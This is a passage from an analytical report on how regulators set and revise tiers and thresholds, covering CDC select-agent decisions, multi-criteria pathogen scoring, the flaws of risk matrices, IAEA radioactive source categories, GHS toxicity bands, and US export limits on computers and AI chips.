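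*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from animals. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) proposed removing three species, mainly because untreated infections usually kill only 1–2% of patients, the bacteria rarely pass from person to person, and antibiotics work. These reasons fit the statutory criteria, but little of this was new. In 2012 CDC had kept the same three species because they were easy to produce and highly infectious through the air, had a low infectious dose, and Americans had no vaccine. In 2024 it still agreed that the infectious dose was low, but it had changed its view, mainly about which properties mattered most.

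Public interest had also changed. In 2012, CDC received no comments on its plan to keep *Brucella* on the list, but in 2020, 325 of 335 comments favoured removing at least one of the species. Most commenters wanted research on better vaccines and tests for livestock. The decision also shows that an agent's reputation as a weapon can fade. *Brucella suis* was one of the first biological weapons that the United States developed, in the 1950s, but CDC noted that scientists had since identified many more potent pathogens.

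Nipah virus moved the other way, into Tier 1. The reasons given in the Federal Register are that it spreads between people, has a fatality rate of 40–100% and a low infectious dose, and causes severe illness and lasting damage to the nervous system. Nine of the ten comments on the proposal opposed it. Eight argued that CDC had not justified treating Nipah differently from other listed viruses in the highest laboratory risk group. CDC answered by repeating the evidence on the disease. It also asserted a great risk of deliberate misuse, which the executive order requires, but its evidence was almost entirely about how harmful the virus is. The change placed little burden on laboratories, because every organisation registered for Nipah already held another Tier 1 agent and had the security in place.

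The third decision concerned the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin. CDC had proposed to keep the toxin in Tier 1 but move the bacteria down, because the bacteria themselves do not normally cause disease. Nine of 14 comments supported the change and three opposed it. The opponents pointed out that many experiments involve both bacteria and toxin, so a laboratory would have to work out which steps fell under which rules. CDC accepted this objection and left the bacteria in Tier 1, although it concluded in the same passage of the Federal Register that they "do not meet the standard of Tier 1".

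An agent can therefore be in the top tier for reasons unrelated to the tier's criteria. The decision is still defensible, because the bacteria and the toxin are hard to separate in practice and mistakes are more likely when the rules change partway through an experiment. But the simpler boundary burdens laboratories that work only with the less dangerous of the two.

### Why agents rarely move down

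*Trimming tiers* calls the system a "regulatory one-way street". Between 2012 and the study's publication in mid-2025, officials added two agents to Tier 1, a relative of the anthrax bacterium in 2017 and Nipah virus in 2024, and removed none. The description is less accurate for the list as a whole, since officials have taken agents off it fairly often. In 2012 CDC removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins and added three, and the 2024 rules removed five more.

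One reason agents stay in Tier 1, according to the study, is that regulators published criteria for adding them but none for removing them. Another is that controls discourage research, so officials get less of the new evidence that might justify relaxing them. Much of the hard data on these agents comes from mid-20th-century weapons research. Wells and her colleagues think plague may be stuck in this way, since weapon makers worked on it in the past but sanitation and medicine now control it well. CDC disagreed in 2012, when it kept plague on the list because of its high mortality, ease of production and spread between people.

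The burden of complying with the controls was an issue from the start. When CDC posted the first full rules in December 2002, it expected them to affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each between $23,400 and $730,400 in the following year (Brickley, *Sweeping controls on select agents*). Researchers told CDC in 2024 that the controls on *Brucella* had held back new tests and vaccines and that fewer people were entering the field. All ten comments on a 2009 proposal to list the SARS virus opposed it, and several argued that the burden would drive experts away and leave the public less safe. These accounts come from people who bear the burden, and they don't measure how much research was lost.

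The benefits are just as hard to measure. The Federal Select Agent Program recorded no thefts in 2024, and none of the 273 reported releases caused illness. This could mean that the controls work, but it could also mean that few people ever try to steal anything. *Trimming tiers* notes that the government has no way to evaluate how much the rules reduce risk.

Regulators have reason to be slower to relax controls on an agent than to tighten them. Overly strict controls hamper research, but regulators can correct that error later. If they de-list an agent by mistake, laboratories may share it freely, and officials then have to find every sample again. CDC faced a similar problem when it listed the SARS virus in 2012. It estimated that 38 unregistered organisations might hold the virus or its genetic material, and any that did had to register, destroy their stocks or transfer them. This concern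 is weaker when an agent only leaves Tier 1, because it stays on the list and its holders stay registered.

CDC also argues that the system is more flexible than critics acknowledge. Laboratories can design their own procedures for meeting many of the requirements, and diagnostic laboratories are exempt if they secure, report and destroy positive samples. CDC cited this exemption in the Federal Register when it declined to de-list the more dangerous type of monkeypox virus, about which it wanted more data.

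*Trimming tiers* proposes published thresholds for moving agents out of the top tier or off the list, modelled partly on the US endangered species list, where the same criteria govern adding and removing a species. An agent might reach a threshold if, for instance, a good treatment became widely available or research showed that its infectious dose was higher than experts had thought. Officials would consider removing an agent from the top tier if it reached one threshold, and from the list altogether if it reached three.

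Published thresholds would give researchers a target, but a single threshold, such as an available treatment, may be too easy to meet. The study found treatments available for 11 of the 15 Tier 1 agents, so most of the tier might qualify for review immediately. Officials would still have to decide how much a treatment should count against a high death rate and a history as a weapon.

The 2024 changes took effect on 16 January 2025. CDC said it might consider additional tiers at its next review. In September 2026 it asked for comments on a new form for reporting select agents found in laboratories not registered to hold them. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a training company's summary, reports at least 100 such discoveries since 2003, many of them old samples left behind by departed staff. The form would not move any agent between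 tiers. A separate federal policy of July 2026, which does not work by tier, ends federal funding for certain experiments that make agents more harmful, as described in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

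## Does scoring reveal a natural line between tiers?

CDC published neither weights nor a passing score for its Tier 1 criteria, so outsiders can't tell how close any agent came to a different tier. Numerical scores would show this, and might even settle where the lines belong if there were a wide gap between the most dangerous pathogens and the rest. In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) scored 73 pathogens to support CDC's regular reviews of the select agent list, and found no such gap. The 73 included 36 select agents that threaten human health, nine former select agents and several newly emerging pathogens.

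### How the scores work

The researchers scored each pathogen from 0 to 10 on 15 criteria, with 10 for the greatest concern. Like CDC's Tier 1 criteria, the criteria cover how easily someone could produce an agent and expose people to it, and how much harm would follow. The team compiled a fact sheet on each pathogen from published research, and specialists checked the data and the scores.

The overall score A is a weighted sum:

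A = a<sub>1</sub>w<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>w<sub>2</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>w<sub>n</sub>

Here a<sub>1</sub> is the score on the first criterion, w<sub>1</sub> is that criterion's weight, and n is the number of criteria. The scoring is additive, so a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another. The researchers divided each total by the total for an imaginary pathogen scoring 10 on every criterion, so all results fall between 0 and 1.

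To set the weights, 13 experts ranked the criteria by importance. They agreed fairly well on some criteria and poorly on others. Ten of them put the death rate first, yet its average rank was 2.8, so the other three must have placed it around ninth. Because they could not agree on an exact order, the experts settled for sorting the criteria into three groups, with the same weight for every criterion in a group. The researchers tried two versions:

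| Weight | First grouping | Second grouping |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Death rate, degree of pathogenicity, severity of illness, rate of transmission, availability of medical countermeasures | Death rate, degree of pathogenicity, severity of illness |
| 2 | The next four criteria | Rate of transmission, availability of medical countermeasures, and one other |
| 1 | The last six | The last nine |

### A continuum of scores

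Before applying any weights, the researchers ranked the pathogens by their plain totals. The order broadly matched the official list, but the ranges overlapped.

| | Range of most scores | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 agents | 0.64–0.77 | The bacterium that makes botulinum toxin (0.44) |
| Other select agents | 0.45–0.70 | The typhus bacterium (0.35) and a weakened anthrax strain (0.31) |
| Pathogens not on the list | 0.09–0.56 | None |

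A pathogen that scores 0.67 could therefore be in Tier 1 or below it, and one that scores 0.50 could be on or off the list.

The researchers then split each total into two scores, one for production and exposure and one for consequences and countermeasures, and plotted them against each other. Most select agents scored high on both. The plot gave more detail than the single ranking, but it too showed "a continuum of scores" with no sharp breaks. Wherever the researchers drew the lines, they classified some pathogens differently from the official list.

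With one pair of lines, eight listed agents fell outside the select-agent region and no unlisted pathogen fell inside it. The same eight fell outside when the researchers applied each set of weights and adjusted the lines to match it. Pillai and colleagues knew the listed agents' scores when they placed these lines, so part of the close match with the list resulted from the placement. They took the match as support for their method. Of the eight agents outside the region, officials had removed only the three *Brucella* species from the list by the end of 2024.

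Two 2023 papers whose titles begin *Application of multi-criteria decision analysis techniques and decision support framework* found the same pattern outside human disease. Pillai, West and colleagues scored 41 animal pathogens on 21 criteria and found no clean break. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues scored 16 plant pathogens on nine criteria, and one listed pathogen, a mildew that attacks maize, fell just below their line. When they lowered the line enough to include it, they also brought in two unlisted pathogens, a soybean rust that officials had earlier removed from the list and a wheat rust.

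### How much the weights matter

Pillai and colleagues also tested whether their results for the 73 human pathogens depended on the weights. They drew thousands of random sets of weights by computer. The top group could count for up to 100 times as much as the bottom group, but never for less than a lower group. They kept the scores fixed and counted how often each pathogen landed in the select-agent region, which they now defined as at least 0.36 on the horizontal axis and 0.56 on the vertical.

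The researchers chose these lines with the help of four imaginary pathogens that plainly don't belong on the list. One never causes severe or fatal disease but has top marks on most other criteria. They discarded any set of weights that put one of the four inside the region, which happened in 3% of cases under the first grouping and 4% under the second.

Most real pathogens stayed put:

| Share of weightings that put a pathogen in the region | First grouping | Second grouping |
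|---|---|---|
| All | 20 pathogens | 10 pathogens |
| About half or more, but not all | 6 | 16 |
| Under 10%, but not zero | 2 | 5 |
| None | About 45 | About 40 |

The choice of weights made no difference to nearly nine in ten pathogens under the first grouping and about seven in ten under the second. The agents of anthrax, plague, smallpox and Ebola were always in the region, and dengue, HIV and Zika never were. Regulators who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still agree about most of the list. But the test kept the experts' broad order of importance, so it can't show what would happen if someone ranked contagiousness above the death rate.

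For pathogens near the lines, the grouping could decide the result:

| | First grouping | Second grouping |
|---|---|---|
| SARS virus | 59.6% | 6.9% |
| Highly pathogenic avian influenza (H5N1) | 0% | 67.0% |
| 1918 influenza virus | 100% | 67.2% |
| Rift Valley fever virus | 69.7% | 93.2% |

Each percentage is the share of weightings that put that virus in the region. The second grouping takes transmission and countermeasures out of the top group, which gives the death rate and the severity of illness more influence. That probably explains why SARS and avian influenza moved in opposite directions between the two columns, even though nothing about either virus changed. SARS spreads between people, whereas H5N1 rarely does but has killed a large share of its known patients.

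### Adding scores or failing on one

The researchers doubted that a sum alone should decide the matter. They warned of "unintended numerical equivalences", where pathogens that differ in important ways can get the same total. They also argued that an attacker would drop any plan with a single flaw that could not be overcome, whatever its other advantages.

Their second method is a logic tree that works as a knock-out rule, with a minimum score for each of nine criteria. A score of zero or two usually failed. Unlike the sums, the tree also accounts for how common a disease already is. Pillai and colleagues give the example of the virus that causes COVID-19, which they did not want regulated during the pandemic because controls would have hindered doctors and researchers.

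The two methods can disagree. Suppose officials score four pathogens on three criteria, weighted 3, 2 and 1. Under the additive rule, they list any pathogen that gets at least half of the 60 possible points. Under the knock-out rule, they list any pathogen that scores at least 3 on every criterion.

| Invented pathogen | Severity (×3) | Contagiousness (×2) | Lack of treatment (×1) | Total | Additive rule | Knock-out rule |
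|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 | 33 | Listed | Not listed |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 33 | Listed | Listed |
| C | 10 | 10 | 2 | 52 | Listed | Not listed |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 | Not listed | Listed |

Pathogen A resembles a common cold. It spreads easily and has no cure, but it does little harm. The sum still ranks it equal to B, a fairly serious disease. The knock-out rule corrects this mistake but wrongly drops C, the worst of the four, because C has one good treatment. It also lists D, which is moderate in every respect.

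The two methods seldom disagreed. Both excluded the same eight select agents and all the unlisted pathogens, although avian influenza came close to the line under one of the groupings. This agreement is reassuring, but the methods are not independent because they share most of their criteria and rely on the same fact sheets.

The two-axis plot combines both methods. High scores can offset low ones within an axis, but a pathogen must clear the line on each axis to enter the region. CDC's Tier 1 test was similar in structure, since it required high marks for both harm and the risk of misuse.

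### Working back from tolerated harm

Pillai, West and colleagues (2022), in *The development and use of decision support framework for informing selection*, applied a knock-out rule to 30 toxins. It removed 17, 11 of them because fewer than 1% of victims die, and left exactly the 13 already on the US list. The researchers used some discretion to reach this result. An effective treatment was supposed to be a reason for exclusion, but they kept botulinum toxin, which has an antitoxin, because hospitals could not treat large numbers of victims quickly and many would need ventilators.

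American rules also exempt researchers who hold less than a set amount of a listed toxin, so officials have to decide what that amount should be. Experts judged how many casualties would amount to a significant threat to public health, and the team settled on 10 people exposed by inhalation or 100 by swallowing. They counted a person as exposed if the dose was large enough to kill or poison half of those who received it. Using deliberately pessimistic models, they estimated how much of each toxin it would take to expose that many people by each route, and proposed the smaller amount as the limit.

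This is close to what Kolber recommends, because the cut-off is defined by consequences. Somebody still has to choose 10 and 100, but people can debate those numbers without knowing any toxicology. The team also asked experts how much toxin a laboratory reasonably needs for research. For five of the nine toxins it modelled, the experts' answer was lower than the limit based on harm. A regulator who wanted to keep amounts to a minimum would therefore set a lower threshold for those toxins than one who wanted to regulate only dangerous amounts.

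### Why grids misrank hazards

A plot with lines across it resembles a risk matrix, a grid that many organisations use to rank hazards. The rows show how likely a hazard is, the columns show how bad it would be, and the colour of each cell shows its priority. Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Hazards of very different size often share a cell, and a smaller hazard can get a higher rating than a larger one.

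*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a post on the management blog Eight to Late, explains that the cause is geometric. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, but the grid's cells have straight edges that cut across it. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and the grid divides each at 0.5. A hazard with 0.45 on both scales has a risk of about 0.20, and the grid rates it low. A hazard with a probability of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 has a risk of only 0.09, but the grid rates it medium because one value is high.

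*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. A US military standard rates the first leak medium and the second high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

The errors are worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which frequency and severity always add up to the same number. If that number is 0.75, the grid above rates a hazard low only when both values are between 0.25 and 0.5, and its risk is then at least 0.125. Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, so the grid ranks the two groups in the wrong order and does worse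 than random guessing.

Cox also worked out how to avoid the worst errors. The highest and lowest ratings must never share an edge, so a grid needs at least three levels. In a three-by-three grid with three colours, only the corner cell for the most likely and most severe hazards can have the top rating. Designers often ignore such rules. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that the grids in most of the papers it examined were coloured inconsistently.

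Pillai and colleagues' region has the same straight edges. A pathogen scoring 0.35 on the horizontal axis and 0.95 on the vertical would fall outside it, while one scoring 0.37 and 0.57 would fall inside. If the scores were true probabilities and amounts of harm, the excluded pathogen would pose more than one and a half times the risk of the included one.

A deeper problem for additive scoring is that the scores are only ranks. Krisper points out that rank numbers show which item is higher but not by how much, so adding or multiplying them has no defined meaning. In the plant study, a step from 4 to 6 means about ten percentage points more crop loss on one criterion and an affected industry about ten times as large on another. Adding the scores counts these two steps as equal unless the weights happen to correct for the difference.

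### Replies from defenders

Some users of risk matrices accept the critics' mathematics but not their conclusion. Talbot (2018) values the matrices because they start a useful discussion, make priorities more consistent and turn decision-makers' attention to the largest risks. Talbot argues that the findings of Cox and other critics hold mainly within the scope of their studies, and that examining a poorly defined matrix apart from its inputs doesn't reflect how matrices are used in practice.

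Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on real data about 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation, the condition under which the warning applies, but the matrix still placed the larger risks above the smaller ones. A clear error appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical hazards. They concluded that the practical problem was limited and that organisations should use a matrix as only one input to their decisions. Their data were an easy test because none of the real infections rated above medium. Even so, the risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000.

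Better design can remove some of the faults. *Improving risk matrices* (Levine, 2012) proposes logarithmic scales, on which each step multiplies the quantity instead of adding to it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) deals with weather services that issue a warning when a category of severity becomes likely enough. If the threshold is 10%, a forecast with a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather produces no warning, although the chance of at least moderate weather is 27%. A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse produces one. Taggart and Wilke solve this by defining the categories as "moderate or worse" and "severe or worse", so that a warning never becomes weaker as the danger grows. This makes the ratings coherent, but forecasters and the people they serve still have to choose the 10% threshold.

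Others would replace matrices rather than repair them. Krisper proposes estimates in real units, with the uncertainty stated. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, rejects the common defence that data are too scarce for this, and wants experts to help build quantitative models instead of filling in cells. That is practical for earthquakes, Wall's example, because geologists have long records of them. Deliberate releases of pathogens are too rare to provide such data. Talbot's defence suits a planning workshop, where people can discuss an odd result and overrule it, but it is less convincing for a control list, where an item's place determines which legal duties apply to it.

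### What the scores expose

Written scores let readers find the judgements behind a classification, many of which come before the weighting. Six of the 73 pathogens had fewer than ten known human cases. Doctors tend to report the severe cases of a rare disease, so Pillai and colleagues changed their scoring rules to give such pathogens fairly low marks for severity and death rate. This sharply lowered the scores of four of them. The team also lowered the death rate it used for Japanese encephalitis from 20–30% to 0.2–0.3%, because 99% of infections cause no symptoms. It left the rate for eastern equine encephalitis at 33%, although 95% of cases are mild.

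The people who set the scores may also have an outcome in mind. In the plant study, Pillai and colleagues acknowledge that experts who recommended changes to a score often knew how the change would affect the result. A scoring system can't prevent this, but publishing each change would let others check it.

Testing different weights shows which disagreements about them would change the result. In the animal study, Pillai and colleagues found that rabies and three other unlisted viruses qualified when all criteria counted equally, but not under the experts' weights and a new pair of lines. Among the human pathogens, none of the weights the researchers tried changed the result for anthrax or dengue, so officials don't need to argue about weights for those two. For SARS, they can focus on whether contagiousness and the lack of a treatment should count as much as the death rate.

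## How have regulators cut a measurable quantity into tiers?

Regulators can sort some hazards, unlike pathogens, mostly by a single measurement. They rank radioactive sources by how much radioactivity they contain, poisons by the dose that kills, and computers by how fast they calculate. This avoids most arguments over how to weigh different criteria, but regulators still have to choose what to measure, how many tiers to have and where to set the cutoffs.

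### Radioactive sources

Hospitals and factories use capsules of radioactive material, called sources, to treat cancer, sterilise equipment and inspect welds. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international standards for radiation safety, sorts these sources into five categories. Its *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005) starts from a source's activity, A, the rate at which its atoms decay. Activity is measured in terabecquerels (TBq), and one TBq is a trillion decays per second.

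Activity alone is a poor measure of danger, because some materials do far more harm per decay than others. The IAEA therefore divides a source's activity, A, by D, the activity at which a source of that material becomes dangerous. A source is dangerous if, when not under control, it could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that reduces their quality of life. To calculate D, experts worked out how much material would give a harmful dose in situations such as handling an unshielded source or breathing in material after a fire. They did this separately for intact and dispersed material and used the lower figure. D is 0.1 TBq for caesium-137 but 2,000 TBq for tritium, a form of hydrogen.

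| Category | A/D | Why the lower limit is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Judgement, to separate the strongest sources from much weaker ones |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Ten times D can threaten life in a fairly short time |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | This is the definition of a dangerous source |
| 4 | 0.01 to under 1 | Judgement, from experience and past accidents |
| 5 | Under 0.01 | Below a set activity, sources are exempt from regulation |

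Blood banks, for example, use irradiators to treat blood before transfusion. A typical one contains 260 TBq of caesium-137, so its ratio is 260 ÷ 0.1 = 2,600, which puts it in Category 1. The ratio gives a first ranking, which experts then adjust. The smallest blood irradiator in the IAEA's data contains 37 TBq. Its ratio of 370 would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA recommends Category 1 for all blood irradiators because it tries to keep each kind of equipment in one category. It also moved some sources used to inspect welds from Category 3 to Category 2 because that work had caused a relatively large number of accidents.

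Under IAEA rules, a regulator may also add up the ratios of sources kept close together and treat them as one source. Ten sources with a ratio of 2 would each be in Category 3, but together they have a ratio of 20 and belong in Category 2. Without such a rule, an owner could stay in a lower-risk category by dividing the same material among more capsules.

The ratio measures only part of the harm. It leaves out clean-up costs, which vary between countries, and other economic damage, which the IAEA had no agreed way to compare. It also leaves out the added risk of cancer, although stronger sources generally carry more of that risk too. A government mainly worried about contaminated streets and closed businesses might therefore want to rank the sources differently.

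### Poisons

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is an international scheme for classifying chemicals and labelling their hazards. It sorts short-term poisons mainly by median lethal dose, or LD50, the dose expected to kill half of the animals in a test. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison. The tenth edition, published by the United Nations (2023), has these categories for chemicals that people might swallow, with doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight:

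| Category | LD50 (mg/kg) | Upper limit ÷ lower limit | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | No lower limit | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | 10 | Danger: fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | 6 | Danger: toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | 6.7 | Warning: harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 2.5 | Warning: may be harmful if swallowed |

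Nothing in particular happens in the body at 50 or 300 mg/kg. According to a 2001 document from the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafted the criteria, the limits came from systems already used in its member countries and in the transport of dangerous goods. Transport officials, for instance, used the Category 1 limit of 5 mg/kg to decide how to pack chemicals. That limit doesn't affect the label for a swallowed poison, because Categories 1 and 2 carry the same words and the same skull and crossbones.

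Other cut-offs would have been just as reasonable. The EPA divides the same scale at 50, 500 and 5,000, so a chemical with an LD50 of 400 is in the second most dangerous of the EPA's four categories but the second least dangerous of the GHS's five. The European Union's rules originally adopted only four categories. The OECD still considered common cut-offs essential, because a shared system fails if each country sets its own. Even common cut-offs can change, and the limit between Category 4 and Category 5 for inhaled gases rose from 5,000 parts per million in 2001 to 20,000 by 2023.

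### Why the bands get wider

In both schemes the bands are roughly logarithmic, with most category limits several times the one before.

Bands that widen as the numbers rise suit a quantity that varies enormously. Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies*, collected LD50 values from 0.02 to 10,000 mg/kg, a 500,000-fold difference. If regulators had divided the scale up to 5,000 mg/kg into five equal bands, the first would hold both a chemical that kills at 1 mg/kg and one that kills at 900, while chemicals at 3,900 and 4,100 would be in separate bands, though the difference hardly matters. The range is even greater for radioactive sources. The IAEA divides a source's activity by the activity considered dangerous, and the resulting ratio runs from below 0.01 in Category 5 to about 19 million for the largest industrial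 irradiators in its data.

Logarithmic bands also suit lethal-dose measurements because the error tends to be proportional to the dose. A result might be half or double the true value, whether that value is 5 or 500 mg/kg. Karmaus and colleagues compared repeated rat studies of the same chemicals and put the margin of uncertainty at 0.24 on a logarithmic scale, which means the true value could differ from the measured one by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction. A chemical measured at 5 mg/kg, the boundary between Categories 1 and 2, could plausibly have a true value anywhere from 2.9 to 8.7 mg/kg.

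On average, a repeat study put a chemical in the same GHS category only about 60% of the time. Of 2,441 chemicals with more than one result, 969, or 40%, fell into at least two categories. Iridium tetrachloride had one result of 4.67 mg/kg, which would put it in Category 1, and another of 1,560 mg/kg, which would put it in Category 4. The team checked whether a chemical's structure, physical properties or use explained the disagreements, and none did. They concluded that the cause was probably natural variation between animals or differences in how laboratories ran the test.

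These figures may somewhat understate how repeatable the test is. The researchers often couldn't tell whether two identical results came from separate studies or from one study copied into two databases, so they kept only one. Where the studies were separate, this removed cases of perfect agreement. But the test would have to be much more repeatable than it appears before regulators could rely on a single result for a chemical near a cutoff between tiers.

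A band should therefore be wide compared with the margin of error. Category 5 is too narrow, because its upper limit is 2.5 times its lower limit, while the margin of uncertainty around a single result spans a factor of 3. A chemical measured in the middle of the category, at about 3,160 mg/kg, could have a true value of 1,820 or 5,500, both outside the category. The middle US categories are wider, each covering a factor of ten, and fewer chemicals fell into more than one US category (809 instead of 969). Part of that difference arises because the US scheme has one fewer category.

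Eye irritation tests also suggest that splitting a category can make results harder to repeat. *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*, a 2026 review, includes an evaluation of 491 substances in which repeat tests confirmed the category for serious eye damage 73% of the time. The GHS lets countries split the next category, irritation, into 2A and 2B, and repeat tests confirmed 2A only 33% of the time and 2B only 16%. In another evaluation, which treated 2A and 2B as one category, repeat tests confirmed it 71% of the time. The two evaluations used different substances, so the split may not explain the whole gap, but a gap this large is a good reason not to split the category.

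The IAEA considered the same trade-off when it chose five categories. Its earlier scheme, as IAEA recounted in 2003, had three and covered a limited range of uses. The agency worried that countries would split the categories in different ways if there were too few, and that too many would imply more precision than the evidence supports. It now advises regulators not to subdivide its categories. The agency gives D to only one significant figure, so ratios of 9 and 11 are hardly distinguishable, although they lead to different categories.

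### Computers that outgrew the limit

Unlike a lethal dose, computer performance rises over time, and the United States has spent decades adjusting its export limits on computers to keep up.

American exporters need a licence to send powerful computers to certain countries, because governments can use these computers to design weapons and break codes. In the 1990s, officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The control list covered computers above 260 MTOPS until 1998, and then above 2,000, according to *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls.

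Faster computers could still go to many countries without a licence, under an exception with its own limits. By October 2000 these were 45,000 MTOPS for one group of countries and 28,000 for a group that worried officials more. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) cited "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry" as the reason for revising them. Three months later, the bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the 28,000 limit to 85,000.

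By 2006 the measure itself had failed. The old formula counted short calculations that cheap processors did for sound and video, which overstated their performance on scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also treated clusters of ordinary processors much like specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were more useful for military work. A cluster built from shop-bought parts might therefore score higher than a machine that mattered more to national security.

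The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the earlier formula with adjusted peak performance. This multiplies a computer's speed in high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The weights roughly reflected how well each kind of machine performed on real tasks. The new limit, above which a computer needed a licence, was 0.75. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5 trillion.

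In choosing 0.75, officials considered what they could realistically control as well as the danger. They noted that China already had clusters of ordinary processors among the world's fastest computers. A machine that could run a weapons simulation in 1998 could still run it in 2006, but controlling it had become pointless because buyers could get the same performance elsewhere.

The new limit also became outdated. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to raise it in 2009, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and again in 2013, according to the same company's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The United States raised its own limit to 1.5 in 2011 and to 8 in 2014, more than ten times the 2006 figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015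 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) raised it again.

The law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before raising the limit each time. In 2006 the process took four months from the international agreement to the American rule, but after the December 2009 agreement the report alone took 14 months.

Officials also left some obsolete thresholds in the rules. One provision spared listed computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an extra review. Once the list began at 2,000 MTOPS, no listed computer was slow enough to qualify, but the provision remained. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that it had been "repeatedly overlooked". Another control, aimed at countries that support terrorism, began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of the 1985 Intel 386 processor. Officials kept this threshold and converted it to the new formula, which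 made it 0.00001, or 1/75,000 of the main limit.

How long a fixed limit lasts depends on how far above ordinary machines it starts. If performance doubles every two years, a limit set at 16 times the speed of an ordinary computer will cover ordinary computers after four doublings, or eight years. Raising the starting point to 32 times adds only two more years. In 2006 officials based a limit for computer software and technical know-how on the chips that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007. The limit was therefore current when it was set, but it stayed current for less than two years.

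The radioactive categories don't become outdated as technology advances, since D depends on how much radiation a human body can stand. Laws that use training compute to single out AI models are more like the computer limits, because developers keep increasing the compute they use.

### Chips built to fit under the line

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips used to train and run AI models. The rule applied to chips that crossed two thresholds, a processing score of 4,800 and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers involved.

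Nvidia's A100 chip reached both thresholds. It could do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower data exchange put the A800 outside the rule, but it was still a powerful chip for training AI models.

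The department rewrote the test in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange threshold, so slowing the connection no longer helped, and added a measure called performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The aim was to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each stayed below 4,800. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by adding sources together, but an exporter can't know how many chips a customer will eventually connect. For chips used in data centres, the new rule had two tiers:

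| Tier | Processing score | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip is in a tier if it fits any row for that tier. Exporters needed a licence to ship upper-tier chips, which the government would normally refuse for China. They could ship lower-tier chips after giving notice, unless the government objected.

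Nvidia then designed the H20. It performed 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a score of 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower tier. Its density was about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it under control despite its score. Neither measure counted memory speed, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model. The H20 could read from its memory faster than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, which China couldn't buy.

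In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China after all, citing the speed of its memory and connections. It allowed sales that summer. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy for more powerful chips, agreeing to consider licences for China case by case if a chip scored under 21,000 and its memory ran at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 4,800 threshold stayed in place, so these chips still needed a licence, but the government no longer expected to refuse it. Nvidia's H200, with a score of about 15,800, fell within the new limits.

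The changes of 2025 and 2026 had as much to do with trade and relations with China as with measurement. The sequence from the A100 to the H20 is better evidence of how thresholds affect chip design. Both times, the manufacturer reduced the quantities used in the rule and kept as much of everything else as it could.

### Notches

Economists call a sudden jump in a tax or duty at a threshold a notch. It differs from a kink, where the rate changes but the total burden still rises gradually. Income tax brackets usually create kinks, because the higher rate applies only to income above the threshold. The licence requirement for chips creates a notch, because one extra point of performance can shut the maker out of the whole Chinese market.

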